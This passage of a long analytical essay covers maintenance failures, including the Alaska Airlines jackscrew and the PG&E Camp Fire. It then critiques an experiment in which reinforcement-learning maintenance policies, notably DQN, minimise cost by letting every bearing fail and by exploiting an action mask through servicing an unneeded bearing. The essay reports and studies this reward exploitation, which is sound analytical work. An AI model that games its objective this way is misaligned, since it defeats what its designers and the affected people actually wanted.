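The NTSB found that the nut wore out because of insufficient lubrication. The recovered screw had no effective grease on its working surface, although mechanics had signed for greasing it four months before the crash. The mechanic responsible thought the job took about an hour, while Boeing estimated about four and a half labour hours. The investigators listed the longer intervals, and the FAA's approval of them, as contributing causes. A longer greasing interval leaves less margin for a poorly done job. After one missed greasing, a screw on a 500-hour schedule runs for 1,000 hours on old grease, and one on a 2,550-hour schedule runs for 5,100.

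Nobody had justified the longer intervals for the jackscrew specifically. The airline used the records of five aircraft to support lengthening the interval between heavy maintenance checks in 1996. The end-play check was part of that package, so its interval lengthened too, much as the interval for inspecting the MD-11's lugs later did. For greasing, the airline cited the manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours. The group that set that figure had not considered the manufacturer's earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the change.

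A check in September 1997 nearly prevented the accident. Mechanics measured the end play at 0.040 inches, the permitted limit, and planned to replace the nut. Three days later another shift repeated the measurement five times, got 0.033 inches, and returned the aircraft to service. It flew nearly 9,000 more hours without another end play check. At the manufacturer's recommended interval, mechanics would have done one at least 1,800 hours before the crash.

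The lubrication interval alone doesn't explain the wear. After the accident, inspectors found reportable problems on six of Alaska's 34 MD-80s and on none of the 62 at US Airways, which greased its jackscrews just as rarely, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). If problems had been equally likely in both fleets, the chance of all six being at Alaska would have been about one in 700. Poor work at Alaska is the most plausible explanation, and it fits the NTSB's finding that the airline's maintenance programme had "widespread systemic deficiencies".

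#### What people infer about cost

The NTSB did not attribute the longer intervals to cost-cutting in any of its 46 findings, and the evidence for that explanation is circumstantial. FAA inspectors who visited the airline after the crash described a very high utilisation rate and an aggressive flight schedule, and found that it had not had a full-time director of maintenance for nearly two years. During the 1997 check, a lead mechanic wrote "PANIC" beside a note about ordering parts and doubted that the aircraft would leave on time. A replacement jackscrew assembly cost $80,000, according to AVM Magazine, and the airline kept none in stock.

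On the other hand, the mechanic who cancelled the replacement said that the wear was within limits, and the rules did allow the aircraft to fly. The direct saving from less frequent greasing was tiny. At about 3,800 flight hours a year, extending the interval from 500 to 2,550 hours saves roughly six greasings per aircraft, or 28 hours of labour. Across 34 aircraft, that is about 940 hours a year, half the working time of one mechanic. An airline that had weighed this saving against the loss of an aircraft would be unlikely to have made the change. It seems more likely that the airline wanted fewer and simpler maintenance visits, and that nobody calculated what this meant for the jackscrew.

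Outside checks on the airline were weak until the crash, after which they became strong. Eleven weeks before the accident, the supervisor of the FAA office responsible for Alaska Airlines warned his superiors in writing that a shortage of inspectors was raising the risk of accidents at the airline. The NTSB concluded that FAA surveillance had been deficient for at least several years. In June 2000 the FAA proposed to suspend the airline's authority to do heavy maintenance, but dropped the proposal when the airline produced a reform plan. That August, Alaska grounded 18 of its MD-80s because a home-made tool might have given false end-play readings. By July 2001 it had added 341 maintenance jobs. A federal grand jury had meanwhile spent three years investigating a mechanic's allegation of falsified maintenance records, but prosecutors brought no charges.

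### The Camp Fire

On 8 November 2018, a worn steel hook snapped on a transmission tower owned by the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The live cable it held swung against the tower and arced, starting a fire (KQED, *State Probe Says PG&E Missed Deadly Flaw on Line*). The fire, known as the Camp Fire, killed 85 people and destroyed 18,804 buildings, according to UPI (2019), including most of the town of Paradise.

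The state utility regulator concluded that PG&E had "failed to maintain an effective inspection and maintenance program" for its transmission lines (Insurance Journal, 2019). PG&E's crews had looked at the line from the ground and the air, but nobody had climbed the tower for a detailed inspection since at least 2001 (Daily Dispatch). The regulator thought that such an inspection might have revealed the worn hook. KTVU's *PG&E failed to inspect aging tower before deadly Camp Fire* reports that one of the 12 violations the regulator found was PG&E's failure to climb the tower when its condition called for it under the company's own guidelines. PG&E estimated from photographs that a neighbouring hook, which did not break, had lost roughly 30% of its metal.

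PG&E accepted that its line had caused the fire. It later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter and one of starting the fire through reckless maintenance. ABC10's *PG&E knew old power line parts had 'severe wear'* reports that critics accuse the company of a deliberate "run to failure" strategy, using old hardware until it broke, and that PG&E denied this to a federal judge. The grand jury testimony might help settle the dispute, but it was still under seal at the time of that report because of a court order in a lawsuit that PG&E had funded.

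The known facts fit several of the mechanisms above. The hook wore slowly over up to 97 years, the age of the line, so a manager could skip climbing inspections for a whole career without consequences. The damage was also more than the company could readily pay. PG&E was bankrupt by the time the regulator's findings came out, and Claims Journal's *PG&E Could Have Prevented Deadly California Fire, State Says* (2019) gives an estimate of $30 billion for this fire and some from 2017.

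But PG&E's shareholders had a great deal to lose, so it is less likely that the company knowingly risked a fire to save money. If a fire like this costs a company $10 billion, cutting the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 million a year, which would pay for many climbing inspections. A profit-maximising company that knew the state of its hooks should have inspected them. PG&E may have underestimated the probability of failure, or assumed that a broken hook would lead only to a repair and a power cut, not a fire. Boeing similarly underestimated the consequences of a bearing failure on the MD-11.

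### Profit and accident rates

We can't infer from two disasters whether pressure for profit usually makes equipment less safe, because nobody investigates a company that lengthens its maintenance intervals and has no accident. Researchers have therefore compared large numbers of firms.

#### Airline profits

Rose studied 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. The comparison controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected all airlines in a given year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is equivalent to a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

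The effect is modest and, in the basic model, narrowly misses statistical significance. The estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which is good evidence against the idea that competent managers at some airlines produce both the profits and the safety. The result came mostly from the smaller airlines, where a margin ten points lower went with roughly 23% to 32% more accidents. Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines, though the accident data were too sparse to show that the groups really differed. Most of the accidents were unrelated to maintenance, so the study is about safety spending in general.

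According to BYU, Madsen's 2013 study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely when an airline's financial results were close to its target. Each 10% deviation in either direction went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Rose's and Madsen's results both suggest that an airline is safer when it does much better than usual. When it does much worse, Rose's results suggest it is more dangerous, while Madsen's suggest it is safer.

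Madsen's pattern makes sense if managers close small gaps by trimming safety spending. A manager who is €100,000 short of a target can reach it by postponing an overhaul, but one who is €5 million short can't, and so has no reason to postpone it. Madsen doubted that managers do this consciously. Rose's pattern makes more sense if struggling airlines run out of cash. Each explanation could be true of some airlines, and the studies cover mostly different decades.

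Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, support the cash explanation with data from outside aviation. They found that workplace injuries increased with a firm's debt and after its cash flow fell, and decreased after its cash flow rose. Firms with more injuries were also worth substantially less. These results suggest that injuries cost shareholders money too, and that some firms cut safety spending because they cannot borrow, even when the spending would pay for itself.

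#### Deregulation and privatisation

Most of the evidence suggests that safety does not get worse when governments expose an industry to competition or sell it to private owners, as it should if the profit motive itself were the main danger. Rose's data showed no increase in accident risk after the US deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978. Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, found that airlines then went longer between engine overhauls, with no matching increase in engine failures. Evans (2007), in *Rail Safety and Rail Privatisation in Britain*, found fewer accidents after privatisation than expected from the trend under the state-owned railway. This comparison can't separate the effect of privatisation from everything else that changed in those years, but it gives no evidence that privatisation made British railways more dangerous.

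The nuclear study has a stronger design. Regulated utilities sold about half of the commercial reactors in the US to independent companies that had to compete on price. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that were not sold, which removes any trend common to both groups. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors generated more electricity. The improvement covered unplanned shutdowns and power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure, although the individual estimates were noisy, according to LSE (2014).

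In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. The effect of the sales was then much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The improvement is therefore uncertain, but neither analysis found that safety got worse.

#### When profit and safety align

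*Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014) offers the explanation that plant managers in a competitive electricity market have their own interest in avoiding safety incidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue for each day it stands idle. Maintenance that costs $100,000 and lowers the chance of a ten-day shutdown by two percentage points is worth $192,000 to the owner, even ignoring accidents. A regulated utility that can pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers has less reason to do the work.

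Maintenance done for profit therefore protects people best when the faults that could cause a disaster also cause frequent, expensive stoppages. A nuclear plant owner who fixes a leaking pump to keep selling electricity also makes the reactor safer. Airlines have a similar incentive to maintain their engines, because a worn engine usually delays many flights before it endangers one.

The jackscrew and the hook, however, wore out without interrupting a flight or cutting anyone's power, so a company that watched its delays and outages would have had no reason to look at them. The statistical studies mostly count events that happen often enough to analyse, so they can't rule out that competition makes failures of this kind more common. If the sales had doubled the chance of a severe accident from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 per reactor per year, fifty reactors would still have had a 90% chance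 of going ten years without one, instead of 95%, and Hausman's comparison would have looked the same.

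## What a learned policy does when failure is only a cost

An engineer who understands a machine can object when a firm prices its failure too low. A reinforcement-learning (RL) algorithm learns only from the costs in its reward, so a loss that its designers leave out has no effect on the schedule it learns. Lee and colleagues tested two such algorithms on their six simulated bearings, and one algorithm let every bearing fail in nearly all of its tests. The researchers attribute this mainly to discounting, but their published figures suggest a simpler cause, which is that their cost model makes a broken bearing cheaper than a working one.

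### How the experiment worked

The simulation replays the lives of six real bearings, which lasted 515, 797, 871, 911, 1,637 and 2,803 steps of ten seconds each on a laboratory test rig. A run lasts 8,000 steps, or about 22 hours. The crew can service one bearing per step, and a serviced bearing is as good as new. As before, a running bearing costs 1 per step, a service 25 and a failure between 100 and 10,000. The learning algorithms cannot repair a failed bearing, so it stays out of action until the run ends and adds no further cost.

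The planner uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the lowest-cost path through a network. At each step it searches the possible action sequences for the next 20 steps. It rejects any that include a failure, so the failure penalty doesn't affect its choice, and picks the cheapest of the rest. It then carries out the first action and searches again.

The first learning algorithm, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the discounted total reward that would follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The second, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), directly adjusts the probability of choosing each action, in small steps. Lee and colleagues trained DQN on 1,500 simulated runs and PPO on 1,000, with a discount factor of 0.99. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds, which determine the random choices in a run.

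For comparison they also tested a simple threshold rule, which services a bearing once less than a quarter of its life remains.

### The main results

Each cell gives the average cost of a run, with the average number of failures out of six in brackets.

| Method | Penalty 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) |
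| Threshold rule | 231,336 (0) | 231,336 (0) | 231,336 (0) | 231,336 (0) | 231,336 (0) |
| DQN | 8,134 (6.0) | 10,534 (6.0) | 13,534 (6.0) | 37,534 (6.0) | 66,856 (5.7) |
| PPO | 15,918 (5.2) | 32,973 (3.4) | 25,330 (5.1) | 47,427 (2.6) | 54,780 (1.2) |

DQN was the cheapest method at every penalty up to 5,000, and it let all six bearings fail each time. PPO had fewer failures but cost more. At a penalty of 10,000 the planner was cheaper than both.

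In these runs, a serviced bearing repeated its original life exactly. Lee and colleagues also ran a version in which a serviced bearing's new lifetime was random. The planner still had no failures, and nearly every bearing still failed under DQN. PPO's failures at the highest penalty rose from 1.2 to 3.8.

The planner took about 90 minutes per run on an ordinary workstation. DQN took about 40 minutes to train and PPO about 68, but once trained, each completed a run in about ten seconds. Lee and colleagues consider this speed an advantage of RL for systems that run for a long time. With six bearings the difference hardly matters, because a run covers 22 hours of operation and the planner needs only about 0.7 seconds to decide on each ten-second step. A larger fleet could make the planner's search much slower.

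The threshold rule's cost looks like a mistake. Running six bearings for 8,000 steps costs 48,000, and each service adds a net 24, because a bearing costs nothing to run while the crew is servicing it. Based on their total costs, the planner made 49 services, one more than the minimum needed to keep all six bearings from failing, and the threshold rule made 7,639, almost one per step. The program was probably servicing bearings that it had just restored. A threshold rule that worked as described, servicing each bearing when a quarter of its life remained, would have made only about 65 services and cost roughly 49,600. That is within 1% of the planner's cost without any search, so the experiment is poor evidence that planning beats a simple rule.

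### Why neglect was the cheapest policy

The paper's published costs and lifetimes are enough to break down DQN's scores, which the paper does not do. The six bearings' lifetimes add up to 7,534 steps. Without maintenance, running the bearings until they fail costs 7,534, and six failures at a penalty of 100 add 600, for a total of 8,134. This is exactly DQN's score. The same calculation gives DQN's scores at penalties of 500, 1,000 and 5,000.

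Under total neglect, every bearing has failed by step 2,803, and the remaining 5,197 steps cost nothing. The planner keeps paying for six working bearings until the end. Before any penalties, it spends 49,176 − 7,534 = 41,642 more than total neglect, so neglect is cheaper until the penalty passes about 6,940 per failure.

A policy could also save some of the bearings and neglect others. Suppose a bearing lasts L steps without a service and needs n services to survive the whole run. Saving it is worthwhile if

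$$8000 + 24n < L + c_f$$

The longest-lived bearing needs two services to prevent failure, so servicing it is cheaper than letting it fail only when the failure penalty exceeds 5,245. The shortest-lived bearing needs 15 services, which raises the threshold to 7,845. The thresholds for the other four lie in between. Letting all six bearings fail is therefore the cheapest policy at every penalty up to 5,000, and DQN's result was the best available under the study's costs.

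PPO's lower failure counts therefore reflect incomplete optimisation rather than greater caution. At a penalty of 5,000, it had fewer than half as many failures as DQN but cost 26% more, so it did worse on the measure it was trained to improve. A plant manager would no doubt prefer PPO's schedule, but better training might have removed the difference.

Lee and colleagues recommend RL for operators who can accept some failures and care about long-run efficiency. DQN's scores don't support this recommendation, because they come from a plant that stopped working after eight hours.

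#### The missing revenue

Operators run bearings because the machines that contain them produce something. The cost model includes the expense of running a bearing but not the income from what the machine produces, so a standstill appears as a saving.

A small income would reverse the result. If each bearing earned 1.02 per running step, 2% more than it costs to run, the planner's schedule would be better than total neglect even at a penalty of 100. If each earned 2 per step, the planner's schedule would make a profit of 46,726, compared with 6,934 for total neglect.

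Other maintenance models avoid the problem in several ways. Wang, Mieth and Aziz Ezzat (2026), in *From Market Signals to Maintenance Decisions*, schedule work on offshore wind turbines to maximise revenue minus maintenance costs. In the simplest version of their model, a service loses the operator

$$K\,\max(0,\; \Delta G - C P)$$

where K is the electricity price, ΔG the output lost to the service, P the turbine's normal output and C the share of it that the grid is already refusing. A service is then cheapest when the turbine would have earned little anyway. In a simulated 600-megawatt wind farm, this information cut annual maintenance costs by up to 10% compared with schedules that ignored the grid.

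*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for RL, includes a plant whose compressors must meet a daily demand. If too few are working, the plant has to buy from outside, so neglecting maintenance costs money. *Hierarchical Framework for Interpretable and Probabilistic Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides the cost of each replacement or failure by the number of cycles the equipment ran, so the cost is smaller when the equipment lasts longer. The age-replacement model similarly divides costs by running time.

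The simplest fix to the bearing simulation would be to make the crew replace whatever fails. Neglect would then save no running costs, and a timely service, at a cost of 25, would be cheaper than a failure at every penalty tested.

Including revenue in the objective would not have rewarded a learning algorithm for greasing Alaska Airlines' jackscrew, because the wear did not reduce the airline's income before the crash.

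### Whether discounting explains the neglect

A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, beyond which costs count for little. The bearings fail much later. Discounted to the start of a run, a penalty of 10,000 at step 515 is worth only about 57. Lee and colleagues argue that future failures therefore become negligible next to the immediate cost of maintenance, which pushes the algorithm towards doing nothing. They call this a plausible explanation rather than a proof, and they list other possible causes, including poor exploration and errors in the network's estimates.

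RL algorithms are commonly trained on discounted rewards but scored on undiscounted ones, a mismatch that *Markov flow policy* (2024) calls "train-test bias". Researchers usually keep some discount because it makes training more stable, as *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) confirmed on its own test problems.

The argument fails for these bearings because the crew can wait until just before failure. A service works as well one step before failure as 500 steps before, and the algorithm observes exactly how much life remains. At that last step, both the service and the failure are near. Discounting from the start of the run shrinks both by almost the same factor, so it can't make one negligible compared with the other.

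Just before failure, the choice is between paying the penalty and paying for a service plus the running costs that follow. With a discount factor of 0.99, those running costs add up to about 100, which brings the cost of servicing to about 125. Neglect is therefore cheaper when the penalty is 100 and more expensive when it is 500 or above. The next table gives the break-even penalty for other horizons.

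| How much of the future counts | Penalty above which a last-moment service is cheaper |
|---|---|
| The next 20 steps, without discounting | 44 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | about 125 |
| Discount factor 0.999 | 1,020 to 1,060, depending on the bearing |
| The whole run, without discounting | 5,245 to 7,845, depending on the bearing |

Lee and colleagues raised DQN's discount factor to 0.999, expecting a longer horizon to encourage maintenance, but found almost no change. In their cost model, a longer horizon makes neglect more attractive because it counts more of the cost of running a working bearing. The planner had no failures even though it looked only 20 steps ahead, a fifth of DQN's effective horizon.

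They suggest that average-reward RL, which minimises the long-run cost per step without discounting, might remove the mismatch. In this simulation it would probably make matters worse. Once all six bearings have failed, every later step costs nothing, so over an endless run the average cost of doing no maintenance approaches zero, however large the failure penalty. Keeping the bearings working costs about 6.15 per step indefinitely.

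As a parallel, they cite Yang, Yang and Shen (2025), who trained an algorithm to allocate radio capacity in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Radio Resource Management*. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 improved its total reward by almost half, and average-reward training gained a further 15%. The reward included the traffic the network delivered, so looking further ahead meant counting more of what the operator wanted, whereas for the bearings it meant counting more expenses.

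#### When a short horizon does cause harm

Training on a short horizon is dangerous when the crew must act long before the failure. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives a simple example. At each step an algorithm can take a reward of 1, but taking it even once leads to a large loss at the end, beyond the horizon on which the algorithm trains. Taking the reward every time is the best policy within that horizon but a terrible one overall. No amount of data corrects this, because the loss never appears in the training objective.

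Some maintenance must be paid for long before it prevents a failure. Suppose the crew had to order and pay for each bearing service 600 steps in advance. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure penalty of 10,000 would be worth about 24 at the time of the order. That is less than the price of the service, so the algorithm would get a higher discounted return by not ordering. Corrosion protection and spare parts with long delivery times raise the same problem.

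Using the same discount factor for training and scoring removes the mismatch, but the horizon can still be too short. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trains and scores its maintenance policies with a factor of 0.8 and compares them with near-optimal solutions, which is a fair test of the algorithms. At that factor, however, a failure 20 steps away counts for about 1% of its cost, so an operator would have to check that the discount reflects its own priorities.

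### Failed learning at the highest penalty

At a failure penalty of 10,000, neither the objective nor the horizon favours neglect, because saving all six bearings costs about 49,000 and losing them all costs 67,534. DQN did not find the better policy, and its cost averaged 66,856. The published mean and standard deviation fit two training runs that lost every bearing and one that saved a single bearing.

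Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows how to tell this kind of fault from a bad objective. In a teaching example, an algorithm moves around a small grid with a goal worth 10 points and pits that normally carry a penalty. Jueng changed the pits to give a reward. When a pit was worth 5 points, the algorithm ended in a pit in all ten training runs, although an exact calculation showed that walking on to the goal was still better. It had settled on the nearer reward before learning the value of the goal. When a pit was worth 20 points, the algorithm again ended in a pit every time, but this was now the best policy, as it is for any pit reward above about 7.8 points. Because the behaviour was identical in both cases, Jueng could tell them apart only by computing the best policy independently.

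The same comparison for the bearings gives three cases.

| Penalty | Cheapest with a discount factor of 0.99 | Cheapest over the whole run | What DQN's final policy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | neglect | neglect | neglect |
| 500 to 5,000 | service | neglect | neglect |
| 10,000 | service | service | nearly total neglect |

In the middle row, maintenance was the better choice under the discounted training objective, but DQN's final policy did none. Learning may have failed there too, or the cause may be how the researchers chose the final policy. They saved a copy of the policy every 200 training runs, tested each copy without discounting and kept the one with the lowest cost. If training produced one careful copy and one that did no maintenance, their costs at a penalty of 1,000 would have been about 49,000 and 13,534, and the researchers would have kept the second. The published results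 don't include the discarded copies, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

#### Why the algorithm rarely saw a failure

DQN learns about actions by sometimes choosing them at random, and in this simulation six of the seven actions are services. At the start of training every choice is random, so each bearing is serviced about once every seven steps and almost never fails. The algorithm therefore learns what services cost long before it has much data on the failures they prevent.

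Random choices later fall to 5% of steps. Even if the algorithm does nothing the rest of the time, these random choices still service each bearing about every 140 steps, which is often enough to keep most of them from failing.

| Lifetime without service | Approximate chance of failing during one training run |
|---|---|
| 515 steps | 74% |
| 797 | 16% |
| 871 | 10% |
| 911 | 7% |
| 1,637 | 0.04% |
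| 2,803 | effectively zero |

Each training run therefore has about one failure in 8,000 steps. DQN updates its network on random batches of 64 stored steps, and fewer than one batch in a hundred would contain a failure. It probably never trained on a failure of the longest-lived bearing. In testing, DQN stopped making random choices and let all six bearings wear out.

This casts some doubt on DQN's success at the lower penalties, because an algorithm that had learned only that services cost money would have earned the same perfect scores. DQN settled on almost the same policy at a penalty of 10,000, which suggests that its match with the cheapest policy at the lower penalties was at least partly luck.

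Learned policies do not always collapse as DQN did. *Maintenance Optimization for Asset Networks with Unknown Degradation Parameters* (2024) reports that RL policies consistently outperformed traditional rules on simulated networks of equipment and in a case based on real X-ray machine filaments.

### Reward shaping and action masking

Lee and colleagues tried two simple ways of making the algorithms more cautious. With reward shaping, they multiplied the failure penalty by ten during training and restored the original penalty for testing. With action masking, they prevented the crew from standing idle whenever a working bearing had less than a quarter of its life left.

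| Method | Penalty 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, shaped | 8,134 (6.0) | 10,534 (6.0) | 13,534 (6.0) | 37,534 (6.0) | 65,744 (4.7) |
| DQN, masked | 33,703 (5.0) | 35,703 (5.0) | 40,928 (5.0) | 58,577 (4.7) | 83,458 (4.3) |
| PPO, shaped | 20,710 (5.1) | 30,087 (4.1) | 28,033 (3.9) | 47,048 (2.2) | 55,429 (1.5) |
| PPO, masked | 56,810 (2.0) | 56,979 (2.2) | 54,924 (2.3) | 58,846 (0.0) | 73,921 (1.1) |

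#### The larger training penalty

Shaping made no difference to DQN at penalties up to 5,000. For test penalties of 1,000 and 5,000, the training penalties were 10,000 and 50,000, high enough to make maintenance the cheapest policy over every horizon in the earlier table. But the researchers chose the final policy by its cost under the original penalty. If shaping did produce a policy that maintained the equipment, this selection would have discarded it for one that neglected maintenance. The result therefore can't show whether shaping failed to change what DQN learned or whether the selection hid the change.

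The selection also favoured maintenance only at a test penalty of 10,000. At that penalty, DQN's failures fell from 5.7 to 4.7, a small difference given only three training runs, and PPO's rose slightly from 1.2 to 1.5.

Reward shaping often means something narrower. A theorem from 1999, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates, covers extra rewards of the form

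$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ is any score assigned to each state, s is the state before an action and s′ the state after it. Adding such a reward never changes which policy is best, because over a whole run the extra terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state. A designer could let Φ fall as a bearing wears, so that the algorithm gets a signal long before a failure. This might have helped DQN at a penalty of 10,000, where the problem was learning. At lower penalties it could not help, because neglect would remain the best policy over the whole run.

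Multiplying the failure penalty changes the objective. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that arbitrary changes to the reward may change which policy is best. The larger penalty here was meant to do that, and an operator who wants one should also use it when selecting and testing policies.

#### The loophole in the mask

Masking had a larger effect, but it only required the crew to service a bearing, not necessarily the worn one. At penalties of 100 and 500, DQN's cost exactly matches that of a policy that services the longest-lived bearing whenever a worn one triggers the mask, leaving the worn one to fail. This policy performs 853 services and loses five bearings. At a penalty of 100, it costs 33,703, the same as the published figure.

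The sixth bearing survived only because servicing it was the algorithm's one remaining option after the other five had failed. The algorithm could not service failed bearings or stand idle. DQN had again found a very cheap policy, in which most of the maintenance went to a bearing that did not need it.

Masks usually remove the unwanted action itself. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) studied masks that block actions the rules of a game don't allow. The masks still worked well as the number of invalid actions grew, whereas penalising those actions sometimes left the algorithm unable to earn any reward. For the bearings, an equivalent mask would block everything except servicing a bearing that is close to failure. The shortest-lived bearing has 128 steps left before it fails when it enters the last quarter of its life, and servicing all six takes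 six steps, so none would fail. Such a mask would amount to the threshold rule and leave the algorithm little to decide.

At a failure penalty of 5,000, PPO with the mask had no failures in any of its three training runs and cost 20% more than the planner. At 10,000, it averaged 1.1 failures and cost 50% more than the planner. A method whose failures return when the penalty doubles is hard to rely on. Constrained and risk-sensitive training methods, which Lee and colleagues did not test, build the reliability requirement into the learning.

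### What the experiment can support

Lee and colleagues gave the planner and the learning algorithms different objectives to show how much the formulation matters. They therefore warn against treating the planner's perfect record as proof that planning is better than RL. A planner that minimised cost over the whole run would also have let every bearing fail at penalties up to 5,000.

The data come from a single set of 17 accelerated laboratory tests, run on a small rig under three combinations of speed and load, according to *Robust-MBDL* (2023), which uses the same collection. Lee and colleagues used six of the tests. With three training runs per setting, some of PPO's results are mostly noise, such as the rise in failures from 3.4 to 5.1 when the penalty doubled from 500 to 1,000.

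Every method also received each bearing's true condition, based on when it would actually fail. A real crew has to estimate this from sensor readings, as Tefera, Van Baelen and colleagues (2025) do in *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models*, using vibration recordings from the same dataset. Errors in these estimates would make it harder for every method, including the planner, to avoid all failures.

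The highest penalty was only 400 times the price of a service. In the earlier example of a wearing part, a limit of one failure in ten million hours implied a penalty equal to the cost of 15,800 planned replacements. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the algorithms would behave with the penalties that a safety-critical operator would need. The code is public, so other researchers could easily repeat the experiment with revenue and larger penalties.

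#### An earlier comparison in power-plant scheduling

Lee and colleagues cite an earlier controlled comparison that avoids the worst of these problems. *Reinforcement Learning and Mixed-Integer Programming for Power Plant Scheduling* (O'Malley, de Mars and colleagues, 2022) compares methods for deciding a day ahead which generators to switch on, when electricity demand and wind are uncertain. It scores every method on the same costs, including $10,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand, so shutting everything down is never cheap.

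The study compared two RL methods with two versions of mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation technique for problems with yes-or-no decisions. The better mixed-integer version, which planned for 13 possible levels of demand, had the lowest average cost at every system size. With 50 generators, its total cost over 40 test days was $78.6 million, compared with $100.7 million for the better RL method and $162.3 million for the other.

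Average results do not show how much RL's performance varied from day to day. On a typical day with 10 generators, both RL methods were cheaper than the simpler optimiser, which plans for a single forecast. An operator who looked only at typical days might have chosen RL. But on the worst days, the weaker RL method cost up to 21 times as much as a schedule made with perfect knowledge of demand and wind. In one case, both RL methods switched off large generators while the wind was strong, could not restart them for several hours and left much of the evening demand unmet.

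The objectives did not match perfectly here either. During training, O'Malley and colleagues took the logarithm of the rewards, because the huge cost of unmet demand could make the algorithms too cautious. This greatly reduces the weight of rare disasters. Suppose one schedule always costs 100, and another costs 90 on 99% of days and 10,000 on the rest. The second costs almost twice as much on average, at 189. But the average base-10 logarithm of its cost is 1.97, compared with 2 for the first, so training on logarithms would favour it. Using logarithms may have contributed to the unmet demand, though the researchers attributed RL's poor results with many generators to the number of possible actions, which doubles with each added generator.

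RL took at most 17 seconds, while the optimiser often used its full ten minutes, so O'Malley and colleagues had RL propose several starting schedules for the optimiser to improve. This cut the average cost of uncertainty (how much more a schedule costs than one made with perfect foresight) by 0.3% compared with the best results from single runs of the optimiser.

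## Ways to build a reliability requirement into a learned policy

Lee and colleagues tested a larger training penalty and a simple mask. Designers can also use constrained training, risk-sensitive objectives, average-cost learning and runtime overrides. Researchers have tried these methods on simulated bridges, compressors and repair networks, with mixed results.

### Constrained training

A constrained Markov decision process keeps two running totals. One is the ordinary cost, and the other is a safety total, which might add 1 for each failure. The designer sets a limit d. Training then looks for the policy π with the lowest expected cost C(π) among those whose expected safety total G(π) stays within the limit:

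$$\min_{\pi}\; C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\pi) \le d$$

Ordinary RL algorithms have no way to handle a limit, so researchers usually attach a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the safety total:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_{\pi}\; \big[\, C(\pi) + \lambda\,(G(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

The designer chooses the acceptable number of failures, and training finds the failure penalty that produces it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty and adjusting the penalty. It raises the penalty if the policy exceeds the failure limit and lowers it if the policy has room to spare. This avoids relying on fixed penalties, which are hard to set and don't guarantee compliance, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods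 in Process Systems Engineering* (2025).

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a proof that solving the problem with a penalty in place of the reliability limit also solves the original problem. Training therefore converges to the best policy as the amount of data approaches infinity, but real training stops long before that. Even a perfect solution meets the reliability limit only on average, and only in the simulator.

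#### What a limit on the average allows

Suppose an operator can maintain each machine in a fleet under a cheap policy or a strict one. The cheap policy costs 10 a year and gives a 4% yearly chance of failure. The strict policy costs 30 and gives 0.1%. The average chance of failure must not exceed 1%. If the operator uses the cheap policy for a share q of the machines, the limit requires

$$4q + 0.1(1 - q) \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le \frac{0.9}{3.9} \approx 0.23$$

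The cheapest solution uses the cheap policy 23% of the time and costs 25.4 per machine, compared with 30 for the strict policy alone. In a fleet of 1,000, about 231 machines get the cheap policy and have nine failures a year in total, while the other 769 have fewer than one. The fleet as a whole meets the limit, but anyone working beside one of the 231 faces a failure risk four times the limit and forty times the risk beside a strictly maintained machine.

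If the operator drew lots again each year, every machine would have the same 1% chance of failure before the draw, but 231 machines would still have a 4% chance after it. To protect everyone, the operator has to apply the limit to each machine in each year, which only the strict policy satisfies.

This example also shows how training with a multiplier can go wrong. The two policies cost the same when the price of a failure is 20/0.039, or about 513. At any lower price the algorithm chooses the cheap policy, and at any higher price it chooses the strict one. Training can therefore alternate between them, because the price rises past 513 while the cheap policy breaks the limit and falls again once the strict policy replaces it. The failure rate averaged over training may be close to 1%, but the policy that the engineer saves at the end may have a failure rate of 4%.

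#### Inspection planning for a ten-component network

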